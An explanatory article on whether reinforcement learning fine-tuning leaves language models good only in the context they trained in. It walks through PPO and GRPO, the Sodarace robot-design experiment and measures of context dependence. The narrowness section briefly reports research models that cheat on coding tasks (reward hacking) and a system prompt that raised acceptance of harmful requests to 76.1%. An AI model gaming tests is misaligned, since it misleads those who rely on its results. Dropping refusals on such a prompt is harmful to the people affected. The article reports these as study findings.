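# Does reinforcement learning fine-tuning make language models that succeed only in the context they were trained for?

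## Training a language model by reward, and three meanings of "works only in its context"

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a developer lets an already capable language model produce outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it to make chat assistants more helpful, to improve models at mathematics and programming, and to train agents that shop on websites or solve puzzles. The scores always come from a particular setting, such as a set of prompts, a simulator, or a website. A model can therefore score well in the setting where it trained and poorly in others, and researchers have been trying to work out when that happens and how severe it is.

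The phrase "works only in its context" can refer to several different findings, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. To tell them apart, readers need some knowledge of how the training works.

### How the training works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

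P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that this product is high for a huge body of existing text. The text that a user or developer supplies at the start is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. Each token in the completion depends on everything before it, so a small change in the prompt can change the entire completion. A condition (or context) affects the completion in this way. It is the part of the input that identifies the model's situation, such as a code for a type of terrain, a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, or the opening description of a game.

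Reinforcement learning adds a judge. In the loop that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, the model generates completions for a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each completion a number, the reward. The scorer may be another network that predicts which answers people prefer, a program that checks a mathematical result, or a simulation. The training software then moves the parameters a little:

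change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(output | prompt)

π is the policy, the model's rule for choosing outputs given inputs, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make this output more likely. The advantage measures how much better the output did than expected. The update makes the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The updated model then generates new outputs and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

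Two algorithms for this update recur in the literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is designed to take several update steps on each batch of samples without damaging the policy. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. It stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token has become, say, 20% more likely, and stops lowering that of a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. This limit is called clipping. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than random. To calculate advantages, PPO uses a value function, a second network that predicts how much reward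 is still to come. For language models this is usually another copy of the model, and it also reads the prompt. Its prediction depends on the situation, so crossing five metres can earn a robot a positive advantage on difficult ground and a negative one on a flat floor.

A second large network takes up memory, and it is hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs (64 in that paper's own training), and each output's advantage is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

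Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal about the task. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping.

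Training of this kind can drag a model a long way from where it began. Lambert lists some of the symptoms: repeated text, switches of language, mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The usual restraint is a KL penalty. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charges the trained model for moving away from it. The charge rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's output distribution P and the reference model's distribution Q:

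KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is zero when the two agree and large when the trained model puts a lot of probability on outputs that the reference model gave very little. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract β × log(P/Q) from the reward at each token, where β sets the strength of the penalty; GRPO puts a KL term directly into the objective. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, a token that has gone from 5% likely to 50% likely gets a PPO-style penalty of 0.04 × log 10, or about 0.09, compared with a reward of perhaps 1 for a correct answer.

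This penalty does not guarantee good behaviour outside the training prompts. Trainers compute it only on outputs for those prompts, so it does not directly penalize changes in the model's responses to other prompts. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now omit it.

### Three questions about a robot designer

This loop scores each output only under the condition it was produced for. For example, suppose a developer wants a model that designs robots. The model receives a terrain and writes a short program that specifies a robot, and a simulator measures how far the robot travels on that terrain. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a model of this kind in *Evolution through Large Models*. Here the language model is the generator, and each robot program it produces is an artefact. The policy, in the sense above, is the generator's. Suppose training covers a low tunnel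 and a field of bumps, and by the end the robots do well on both.

We can test whether an artefact works only under its own condition by trying it under another. If the tunnel robot makes no progress on the bumps, it is a specialist. The test compares one program on two terrains, and it would run the same way if a human engineer had written the program.

A design that works only in its context may be what the designer wants. In *RoboMorph*, Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose robot bodies for four terrains, kept the fastest, and gave those back to it as examples for the next round. Reinforcement learning trained the controllers that moved each body, but GPT-4o itself was not changed. The search produced a long-limbed quadruped for ridges, a low one on wheels for flat ground, and a six-legged body with splayed legs for ice. For a course with overhead beams, it produced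 something close to the flat-ground design with shorter limbs, which makes sense because only the headroom differed. The researchers count these tailored bodies as a success, which seems right, since an ice robot's slowness on a dry floor is a problem only if somebody has to use it there.

A generator has a conditional policy if its outputs differ systematically between conditions. The test here is to give it the tunnel as input, then the bumps, and compare the programs it writes.

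Whether a policy needs access to the condition depends on how much the conditions conflict. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, by Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, works through a simple case in which an agent must reach a target and the condition determines which target counts. If the targets overlap, a policy without access to the condition can head for the area they share and lose little. If they lie apart, it has to visit each in turn, and its average performance can be arbitrarily poor. The argument is about control policies, but it also applies to language models. For example, if one body could handle both the tunnel and the bumps, a generator that always wrote that body would succeed.

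Another question is whether the generator works for conditions it was never trained on. We can test this by entering a staircase, or a tunnel half as high as those in training, and checking whether the resulting robot can move there. People who worry about narrow training usually have this question in mind, and good answers to the other two do not settle it.

Suppose one generator has in effect stored two programs and uses the terrain input to select between them, while another has learned how the height of the ceiling relates to the height of a body that fits under it. Both write a squat robot for the tunnel and a high-stepping one for the bumps. In both cases, the squat robot stalls on the bumps and the high-stepping robot jams in the tunnel, so the two generators' artefacts are equally specialised and their outputs follow the terrain equally closely. Given the lower tunnel, the generator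 that learned the relation writes a flatter robot, while the other writes its old tunnel robot, which does not fit, or something that does not run. Comparing their robots on the two trained terrains could not have revealed this difference.

Sometimes a system's design makes it impossible to test the system in a new context. In one version of the model that Lehman and colleagues built, each terrain had its own learned code, so they had no code to give the model for a new terrain.

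Tasks a model was never trained on also vary in how closely they resemble its training tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, which they call in-domain, from a move from shopping to mathematics, which they call cross-domain. They point out that much of the reported evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is in-domain. *DeepSeekMath* reports a gain of this kind. Reinforcement learning on mathematics questions related to two English benchmarks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CMATH, a Chinese mathematics benchmark outside the reinforcement learning set, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

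### Three ways to fail elsewhere

Suppose the generator does badly outside its trained condition. Badly compared with what?

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and tested it on two environments left out of that training. Its success rate in the shop rose 23.6 percentage points from 34.4%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it stayed about the same, going from 12.5% to 12.8%. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it fell from 25.8% to 10.8%, a loss of earlier ability. The final scores on Sokoban and ALFWorld are similar, so the scores from before training are needed to tell these results apart. The difference matters to a user, because the trained model solves about as many puzzles as before but completes fewer than half as many household tasks.

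The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so the researchers first trained it there for 20 steps and measured all changes from that point. The ALFWorld drop measured from the original model could therefore be larger or smaller than the reported one.

A generator can also fail by ignoring the condition and producing one output for every condition. This failure can show up even without new terrain, because a single robot for both the tunnel and the bumps may do poorly on one of them. Early runs by Lehman and colleagues tended towards a single program that did reasonably well on some of the terrains. Ignoring the condition is easy to confuse with single-output collapse, in which the generator writes one program, with little variation, whenever it sees the tunnel and a different one whenever it sees the bumps. Such a generator has lost its variety but still responds to the terrain.

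The opposite combination also occurs and is harder to spot. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write out their reasoning before they act. The reasoning varied from one sample to the next, so entropy, the usual measure of randomness in a model's outputs, showed no problem. Yet the reasoning followed the same templates whatever the input was, a failure they call template collapse.

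Their explanation starts from how advantages are calculated. When every sample for a prompt earns the same reward, the advantages are zero, so the task contributes nothing to the parameter update. The KL penalty and a commonly used bonus for randomness still contribute, by about the same amount for every prompt. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied, the task's contribution grew with the variation, while the contribution from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. The sizes of these contributions alone would not prove that the penalty and bonus erase differences between inputs. The better evidence is that when the researchers updated the model only on the prompts with the most varied rewards, its reasoning depended more on the input and its task performance improved.

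A model can also score poorly because its training run broke down. Researchers say that such a run "diverged", but this is different from KL divergence, the number defined above. Any fine-tuning that changes a model's outputs produces some KL divergence, and a large value is not in itself a fault. A training run diverges when it breaks down, for instance when the reward collapses and never recovers. Lehman and colleagues use both senses within a few lines, adding a KL term to the reward and then leaving a small number of runs that diverged out of their averages. Calling the breakdown a "diverged run" helps avoid confusion. If a model from such a run fails on every terrain, including its own, its failure on the others is not evidence that training made it a specialist.

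## The 2022 Sodarace experiment

The robot designer described above is a simplified version of one that Lehman and colleagues built at OpenAI. They were interested in open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new things, such as biological evolution and human technology. They argued that people invent things to suit their surroundings, and that each invention changes the surroundings for the next inventor. For example, the door makes the key worth inventing, and the key leads to the lock pick. To imitate this, they wanted a language model that could take in its surroundings and write a program for an object that works there. They hoped to get a robot that suits one particular terrain, and they reported it as a success.

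### How the model learned to write robots at all

The experiment used Sodarace, a two-dimensional physics simulation in which robots are made of point masses connected by springs. The springs all stretch and contract with the same period, but each has its own amplitude and timing, and a good combination makes the robot walk, hop or roll. The model writes a Python program that outputs the robot's masses and springs, and the robot's score is the distance its centre of mass moves in a fixed time.

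Reinforcement learning could not start from an ordinary code model. Such a model had never seen a Sodarace program, so almost none of its attempts would have worked, and the training needs some successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore needed many working robots first, but they had only a few crude ones they had written by hand.

"Evolution through Large Models" used evolutionary search to generate the missing training examples. A language model with 300 million parameters, trained on programmers' code edits, proposed changes to a robot program, and an algorithm called MAP-Elites decided which results to keep. MAP-Elites sorts robots into a grid, here 12 × 12 × 12 cells by height, width and mass, and keeps the best robot found so far in each cell, so a tall, thin robot can survive even if every squat robot is faster. Each run tried about a million edits and tested the robots only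 on flat ground.

In the second stage, the researchers trained language models on programs the search had found. For each cell of the grid, they included every program that scored at least a set fraction of the best score any run had reached there. A cutoff of 50% gave 280,000 programs, while 80% gave 95,000 that were better on average but less varied. A 300-million-parameter model trained on either set could write many kinds of working robot, but it had no terrain input, so it couldn't tailor them to a particular terrain.

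The researchers excluded one family of robots from these datasets. These robots descended from a ring of masses around a centre and scored well on flat ground. But many of them moved by exploiting chaotic dynamics, so a small change in starting position could make them fail, and preliminary experiments suggested that training on such robots harmed the later reinforcement learning. They seemed to work only in the setting where the search had scored them, even though the search had not changed any policy's weights to produce them. A robot's failure on new ground is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning unless we know how other robots from the same family perform there.

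### Giving the model a terrain

The second-stage model assigns a probability to a program x, one token at a time. The third stage had to make that probability depend on a terrain t. Lehman and colleagues did this with a terrain embedding network. A language model converts each token it reads into a vector, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. The terrain embedding network converts the terrain into a vector of the same length, and the model receives this vector as if it were a piece of text at the start of the program. If f(t) is the vector, the probability of a program becomes

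p(x | t) = p(x₁ | f(t)) × p(x₂ | x₁, f(t)) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, f(t))

Every token now depends on the terrain, and the rest of the language model's architecture can stay as it is. At the start of training, though, the new vector is meaningless to the model. Reinforcement learning has to train the network to produce useful vectors and the language model to respond to them, with only the distance the robots travel as feedback.

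The researchers tried two versions. The simpler one learns a separate vector for each terrain, as if the terrain were a new word in the model's vocabulary. Models of about this size use vectors of 1,024 numbers, so three terrains add only about 3,000 parameters to the policy. The other version feeds a picture of the terrain to ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, and uses its output as the vector. This adds more than 20 million parameters, which also have to be trained using the reward. Unlike the simpler version, it can accept a picture of a terrain it wasn't trained on.

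### Terrains that no single robot could master

In the early runs, training had drifted towards a single program. To prevent this, the researchers picked a few conflicting terrains, so that a generator that ignored its input would do poorly. By Beukman and colleagues' argument, a policy without access to the condition does worst in this situation.

Two of the terrains have a wall, one on the left and one on the right. The reward counts distance in either direction, and none of the models' robots could climb a wall, so a robot has to move away from the wall to earn much. The third terrain is a tunnel that only short robots fit into, and short robots tend to be slower than tall ones. The fourth is bumpy. Robots that run well on flat ground tend to do badly on it, so a generator has to change how its robot moves, and changing its size isn't enough. The researchers trained separately on two sets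 of terrains, one with both walls and the tunnel and the other with both walls and the bumps. Each terrain in a set came up equally often.

This choice of terrains partly determines the result. A robot that heads right will run into the right-hand wall however its designer was trained. Two mirror images of a single design would each succeed on one wall terrain and fail on the other, so such failures result from the terrains themselves.

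The tunnel should be a milder case. A short robot that crawls to the right through a tunnel should also crawl to the right on open ground, though it would probably lose to a taller robot there.

### Training and the yardstick

The reinforcement learning used PPO. Each iteration covered 1,024 programs for randomly drawn terrains, and a run lasted 100 iterations, so it scored about 102,000 robots, a tenth as many as one run of the evolutionary search had tried. The value function had its own terrain embedding network.

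After early trials, the researchers decided they needed a KL term in the reward, which penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model. They used the second-stage model as the reference. It has no terrain input, so it gives a program the same probability whether the terrain is a tunnel or bumps. The penalty therefore pulls the outputs for every terrain towards the same set of flat-ground robots.

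The researchers used two datasets (the 50% and 80% cutoffs) and two sets of terrains. For each combination, they made three runs with different random seeds and averaged the scores of the resulting models' robots on each terrain.

For comparison, they drew 1,024 robots at random from the dataset and another 1,024 from the second-stage model, tested them on each terrain, and took the best of each set. This baseline is demanding because it compares the average robot from the model trained with reinforcement learning against the best of 1,024. It is also a natural choice, because anyone with the second-stage model and a simulator could find a decent tunnel robot this way without reinforcement learning.

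### What the trained models wrote

After training, the models tended to write nearly the same robot every time for a given terrain, but different robots for different terrains, such as very short ones for the tunnel. In the terms used above, this is single-output collapse within each condition and a conditional policy across conditions. Lehman and colleagues did not regard the collapse as a fault, since a fixed terrain should have one best robot and a model that maximises reward has little reason to write any other. They did expect it to become a handicap in a world that keeps changing, where a designer needs some variety to fall back on.

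In most cases the trained models matched or beat the best of the 1,024 samples, though not always by a significant margin. The gains were clearest with the 50% dataset. On the set with the tunnel, the version with learned codes outscored both the best robot from the dataset and the best from the second-stage model, and the set with the bumps showed a similar pattern. With the 80% dataset, reinforcement learning still improved on the second-stage model but only matched the best robot from the dataset. One reason is that the scores to beat were higher. On the tunnel set, the 80% data gave better scores at every stage, including before reinforcement learning. The final models trained from the 80% data scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than those from the 50% data.

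Reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to write, on its first attempt, a robot about as good as one that a search through 1,024 samples would have found. This suggests that much of the training consisted of matching robots the model could already produce to the right terrain. Earlier experiments also point this way. In those, the evolutionary search had happened to find a wheel-shaped robot, which passed through the second stage into the third, where repeated runs of reinforcement learning converged on it for the bumpy terrain. The searches for the final experiments never found a wheel, so reinforcement learning did not have that design to draw on.

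The scores support the claim that the policy is conditional. If no robot can climb a wall, a generator that writes the same robot for every terrain will do badly on one of the two wall terrains, so a generator can score well on both only by using the terrain input.

The claim that the robots fail on other terrains has much weaker support. The paper describes the robots as doing well on their own terrain "while failing to locomote on the other terrains", and it links to videos, but it gives no scores for a robot on a terrain other than its own. It is therefore unclear whether the tunnel robot stands still beside the left wall or only moves more slowly than a taller robot, though slow progress seems likelier, as argued above. It is also unclear how many robots the researchers tested this way, or whether every pair of terrains gave the same result.

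The paper also doesn't report how the best tunnel robot among the 1,024 samples from the second-stage model performs on the bumps. That robot was produced without reinforcement learning on terrains. If it too makes no progress on the bumps, the narrowness of the trained model's robots comes from Sodarace, where a body of masses and springs rarely suits two kinds of ground, and not from the training. Another of the paper's videos gives some support for this: several robots that run well on flat ground fail on the bumps. The researchers already had the simulator and both sets of robots, so running each robot on each terrain would have taken them very little work. They had no strong reason to do it, since they wanted to know whether the model could produce a suitable robot for each terrain, and the scores they published are enough to answer that.

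### Runs that broke down

Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the third stage was brittle. Some runs diverged, and some results were inconsistent between runs. They left diverged runs out of the averages but do not say how many, or which settings these came from. Each combination had only three runs, so excluding one leaves an average of two. The published scores describe runs in which training worked, so they are not an estimate of how a new run would perform.

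Runs with the image-reading network diverged more often. The researchers found this unsurprising, because that version has far more parameters to train and had very little data to train them on. Each terrain had a single picture, so a network that can learn to distinguish thousands of objects was trained on only three images.

The starting data also mattered, with training more stable from the 80% dataset than from the 50% one. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers built a third dataset of about 13,000 programs from only the final champion of each cell in each search. Reinforcement learning from a model trained on this set was unstable, and they concluded that the set was too small. Its uneven quality may also have contributed. Each champion was the best robot its search had found for that cell, but the champions from some searches were much weaker than those from others. The experiment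 does not separate the effect of this unevenness from that of the set's size.

### New terrains

All of these results are for terrains used in training. The paper lists performance on new terrains as an important question for future work, and the researchers expected that handling them would probably take further training. An easy first test would have been to train the image-reading version on only the walls and the tunnel, then give it a picture of the bumps. The paper reports no such test.

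An experiment in the paper's appendix does come close. Lehman and colleagues trained a model with the image-reading network on tunnels of many heights. Taller robots are faster but need more headroom, so the best policy is to write a robot about as tall as the tunnel allows. A model that did so would have learned the relation between ceiling and body described earlier.

The models did not learn to adjust the robot's body to the tunnel's height. Training repeatedly ended with the same robot for every tunnel. That robot did reasonably well at almost all heights but could not get through some of the tunnels at all, so the models could have earned more reward. The researchers guess that reinforcement learning finds a single compromise robot more easily than a rule for adjusting the body, and that training settles on the compromise whenever it scores tolerably well. If so, the conflicting terrains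 of the main experiment worked because every compromise scored badly on them.

That is plausible, but the appendix does not establish it. The experiment differed from the most successful runs in two ways. The terrains varied smoothly, and the model received them through the image-reading network, which was the less reliable version even with three sharply different terrains. The compromise may have been too attractive, or the network may never have learned to tell a high ceiling from a low one, leaving the language model without usable information about the height. Runs with a separate learned code for each of several heights would have helped distinguish these explanations.

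The model also seems to have had trouble with unfamiliar robots before reinforcement learning began. In informal tests on the second-stage model, the researchers added comments to the training programs giving each robot's height, width, mass and score. The model could learn to write a robot to a specification if the comment came before the program, and to predict a robot's properties from its program if the comment came after. Both worked on robots like those in the training data. But when the researchers held out a range of widths and heights, the model struggled to hit targets within that range, even though its samples as a whole covered it. It also predicted scores for the excluded ring-shaped family little better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.08 between predicted and actual scores (1 would be a perfect ordering).

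This affects how much of the failure should be attributed to reinforcement learning. A generator that has not learned well how a body's dimensions relate to its program before reinforcement learning has little to extend to new terrains, whatever the reward does to it afterwards. The researchers tried starting the varied-tunnel experiment from a model that had learned to write robots to a specification, hoping this knowledge would carry over, but it did no better than the others.

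### Attempts to repeat or extend it

No one seems to have published a replication of the third stage. CarperAI, an open-source research group, set out to reproduce the whole pipeline, and the milestones in *ELM*, an early version of its code, included a third stage with PPO. In the packaged release, *OpenELM*, CarperAI reported that it had implemented "everything except the conditional RL part". The later architecture of *OpenELM* keeps Sodarace as a setting for evolutionary search but has no reinforcement learning component. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) also returned to the robots in *Language Model Crossover*, a follow-up that Lehman co-wrote. They generated new robots by putting a few existing programs into a prompt and letting a language model continue the pattern, and they left fine-tuning to future work.

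The closest later experiment with reinforcement learning uses a different simulator, the construction game Besiege. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to design machines in the game, which simulates physics. Like Lehman and colleagues, they started with too few working examples, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 9,982 valid machines for the model to imitate. They then applied GRPO for 400 steps on one of two tasks. The movement task rewarded the distance a vehicle travelled. The throwing task rewarded the height a boulder reached multiplied by the distance it covered, but only if the boulder rose above three metres, so that a machine could not succeed by rolling it along the ground. A machine that broke the construction rules scored zero.

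Here too, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of the model's outputs. On the throwing task, its outputs became less random during training despite a KL penalty. The machines improved mainly through adjustments to positions, supports and orientations. Once training concentrated on one family of designs, the model rarely found a different mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues give figures for a change of task, which the Sodarace paper does not. They asked the model trained on throwing for vehicles, and the model trained on movement for throwing machines. Each row below summarises 50 machines.

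| Task tested | Training of the model | Valid machines | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Imitation only | 40 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| Movement | Reinforcement learning on movement | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |
| Movement | Reinforcement learning on throwing | 28 | 4.57 | 43.70 |
| Throwing | Imitation only | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 |
| Throwing | Reinforcement learning on throwing | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 |
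| Throwing | Reinforcement learning on movement | 11 | 0.13 | 5.36 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of good designs was not purely memorised for one task. Consistent with this, the throwing model's best vehicle travelled more than twice as far as the best one from imitation alone. But the best result of 50 attempts depends heavily on luck, and that one vehicle accounts for about a fifth of the total distance in its row.

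The mean scores cannot show whether the benefit of training carried over to another task. Training on movement raised the mean movement score from 4.67 to 5.05, but the 95% confidence interval around the second figure runs from 2.89 to 7.21, so training made no clear difference to the average even on its own task. The throwing scores are noisier still, since roughly four machines in five were invalid.

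The number of valid machines is more informative. The model wrote 40 valid vehicles out of 50 before training on throwing and 28 after, and the confidence intervals for the two proportions barely overlap. This looks like a real loss of an earlier ability. The loss hardly shows in the mean score because the valid vehicles went further on average after the training.

These figures measure the model, not its individual machines. The researchers gave the throwing model a new request and scored what it wrote. They don't report testing a finished catapult as a vehicle, which would have been equivalent to running the tunnel robot on the bumps.

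## How dependence on a condition is measured

The Sodarace paper gives scores for robots only on their own terrains. A cross-evaluation table would also include their scores on the other terrains, with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition. Several common measures summarise such a table. Others need no task scores and track how much a model's outputs change when its input changes.

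### The cross-evaluation table and the starting model

Suppose a developer makes three copies of a robot-designing model and trains each copy on a different terrain. The developer then asks each copy to design robots for all three terrains, and runs each robot on the terrain named in the request. The invented scores below are average distances in metres.

| Model | Tunnel | Bumps | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
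| Trained on the tunnel | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Trained on the bumps | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Trained on the wall | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The mean is (8 + 9 + 10) / 3 = 9 metres on the diagonal, where the training and test terrains match, and 18 / 6 = 3 metres in the other six cells. The usual summary is the difference between these means, here 6 metres.

The table needs a row for the starting model, because a gap of 6 metres can arise in two ways. If the starting model was weak and scored 2, 3 and 4 on the three terrains, a mean of 3, then each copy improved on its own terrain while scores on the other terrains stayed the same on average, so the training failed to transfer. If the starting model was strong and scored 6, 7 and 8, a mean of 7, then training raised the mean score on the trained terrain by 2 metres and lowered it on the others by 4, so the copies lost an ability they used to have.

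*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes that row and reports changes from it. The held-in gain is the average change in the environment a model trained in, and the held-out gain is the average change in the others. The weak starting model above gives a held-in gain of 6 and a held-out gain of 0, while the strong one gives 2 and −4. In both cases the held-in gain exceeds the held-out gain by 6, the same as the original gap. The starting scores cancel because a full table gives each terrain the same weight on the diagonal as off it.

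The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO, each time in one of five text environments, and tested every resulting model in all five. The five models with 3 billion parameters averaged 76.4 in the environment they were trained in and 29.0 in the others. The starting model averaged 25.7, so training raised the mean score by about 51 points in the training environment and about 3 in the others. The 47-point gap therefore reflects a large gain in the training environment, not an average loss elsewhere.

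The starting scores cancel only in a full table. A single row mixes differences in difficulty between environments with the effect of training. Before any of this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.8 in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and averaged 16.7 in the other four environments. After training in BabyAI, it scored 68 points higher there than its average elsewhere, but 45 points of that gap existed before the training.

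Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. The same BabyAI model has an average held-out gain of +1.40, but its score in the online shop rose from 15.3 to 28.4 while its score on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Anyone who wants to use the model for household tasks needs to see the score for each environment. Comparing gains between environments is also risky, because a model that starts at 61.8 out of 100 can gain at most 38.2 points.

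Researchers often report only how much one model's score changes between two conditions. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example summaries, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a network that predicts human preferences. Performance dropped about the same amount from Reddit to news for both, but the RLHF model wrote better summaries of both kinds. Comparing only the drops would miss that difference.

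### Narrowness

Some learned behaviours have no natural score. A developer might want to know whether a habit that a model picked up under one system prompt appears under others. For this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, define narrowness. If B(s) is the rate of the behaviour under system prompt s, then

narrowness = B(training prompt) − average of B(s) over the other prompts

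The average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour, because a model may comply with those without training. For example, a system prompt telling the model to accept harmful requests raised the acceptance rate of an untrained Qwen3-4B from 0% to 76.1%. Counting such a prompt would make a trained behaviour look more widespread than it is.

The measure also applies to the robot designer. Suppose the generator writes a body low enough for the tunnel 95% of the time when its input is the tunnel, and 5% of the time otherwise. Low bodies then have a narrowness of 90 percentage points. This is probably desirable, since the generator is fitting the body to the terrain. For a habit such as cheating on tests, the same figure would mean that the model still cheats almost every time under the training prompt but rarely elsewhere.

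A narrowness near zero can mean either that a behaviour generalises broadly or that it is rare under every prompt. One model trained by Zhao and colleagues cheated on 69.0% of coding tasks under its training prompt and 69.5% under the other prompts, for a narrowness of −0.5. Another, trained with a penalty that suppressed cheating, cheated on 0.2% under its training prompt and never under the others, for a narrowness of 0.2. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a small value as a sign of broad generalisation only if the behaviour remains strong, so readers need both rates as well as the difference.

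Narrowness has the same weaknesses as a single row in a cross-evaluation table. It doesn't account for how often the starting model showed the behaviour under each prompt, which matters unless that rate was close to zero. It also depends on which other prompts the researchers chose. An average of 50% across those prompts could come from a behaviour that appears half the time under every prompt, or from one that always appears under half of them and never under the others.

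### Mutual information

Researchers must choose which behaviour to count before they can calculate narrowness. Mutual information, by contrast, covers every way outputs depend on inputs. Wang and colleagues use it to detect template collapse, the failure described earlier in which an agent's reasoning varies between samples but does not depend on the input.

The calculation starts from entropy, which measures how unpredictable an output is:

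H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. An output that is always the same has an entropy of 0 bits, and a choice among four equally likely outputs has 2 bits. Let X be the condition and Z the output. H(Z) is the total variety across all conditions, and H(Z|X) is the average variety that remains once the condition is known. The mutual information I(X;Z) makes up the difference:

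H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Mutual information measures how much the condition and the output tell you about each other. The table compares four possible generators across four equally likely terrains. Its last column gives Wang and colleagues' names for the four combinations of high and low values.

| What the generator writes | Total variety H(Z) | Dependence I(X;Z) | Variety within a terrain | Name |
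|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four robots, with a different four for each terrain | 4 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | Diverse reasoning |
| One fixed robot per terrain, all different | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | Compressed reasoning |
| One of the same four robots at random, whatever the terrain | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | Template collapse |
| The same robot every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Low-entropy collapse |

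The trained Sodarace models come close to the generator with one fixed robot per terrain. Variety within a terrain can't distinguish that generator from the one that always writes the same robot, since it is 0 bits for both. Total variety is 2 bits both for that generator and for the one that picks at random, so it can't distinguish those two either.

Dependence can also decrease gradually. Suppose the generator with one fixed robot per terrain instead produces a common fifth robot half the time. Total variety is still 2 bits, but only 1 bit depends on the terrain. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if a fraction α of a model's outputs comes from a template shared by all inputs, the mutual information is at most (1 − α) times what it would be without the template.

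Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts because there are too many possible outputs. Wang and colleagues estimate them from outputs already produced during training. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including one it wrote for a different prompt, so they take a batch of P prompts, each with several outputs, and calculate the probability of every output under every prompt. If the outputs depend on the prompts, each output should usually be most probable under its own prompt. Retrieval accuracy is the share of outputs for which this is true. When the model ignores its prompt, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, 1/P, which is 1.56% for a batch of 64 prompts and 12.5% for the eight prompts per batch in most of their training runs.

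The same probabilities also give an estimate in bits:

I(X;Z) ≈ average of log₂ [ p(output | own prompt) / mean of p(output | prompt) over the batch ]

In the four-terrain example, a robot that the generator writes only for the tunnel has a probability of 1 given the tunnel and a mean probability of 1/4 over the batch. The ratio of the two is 4, and its log base 2 gives an estimate of 2 bits. If the generator instead picks at random from the same four robots for every terrain, both probabilities are 1/4 and the estimate is 0.

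Poole, Ozair and colleagues analysed estimates of this form in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). On average, the estimates do not exceed the true value. They also can never exceed log₂ P, where P is the number of prompts, because the mean includes the output's own prompt. The estimate is therefore at most 3 bits with eight prompts and 6 bits with 64. With eight prompts, a model that tells those eight apart perfectly gets the same 3 bits as one that could tell thousands apart. Leaving the output's own prompt out of the mean gives an upper bound instead, but this bound is of little use when a model has collapsed to one output per condition. The other prompts then give that output almost no probability, which makes the bound very large.

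Wang and colleagues tested the approach on training runs that differed in the strength of the KL penalty and of the bonus for randomness, and in how strictly training favoured prompts with varied rewards. Across these runs, one version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the task success rate, while the correlations for entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. In runs without this prompt selection, retrieval accuracy began to fall before the success rate did, so it could serve as an early warning.

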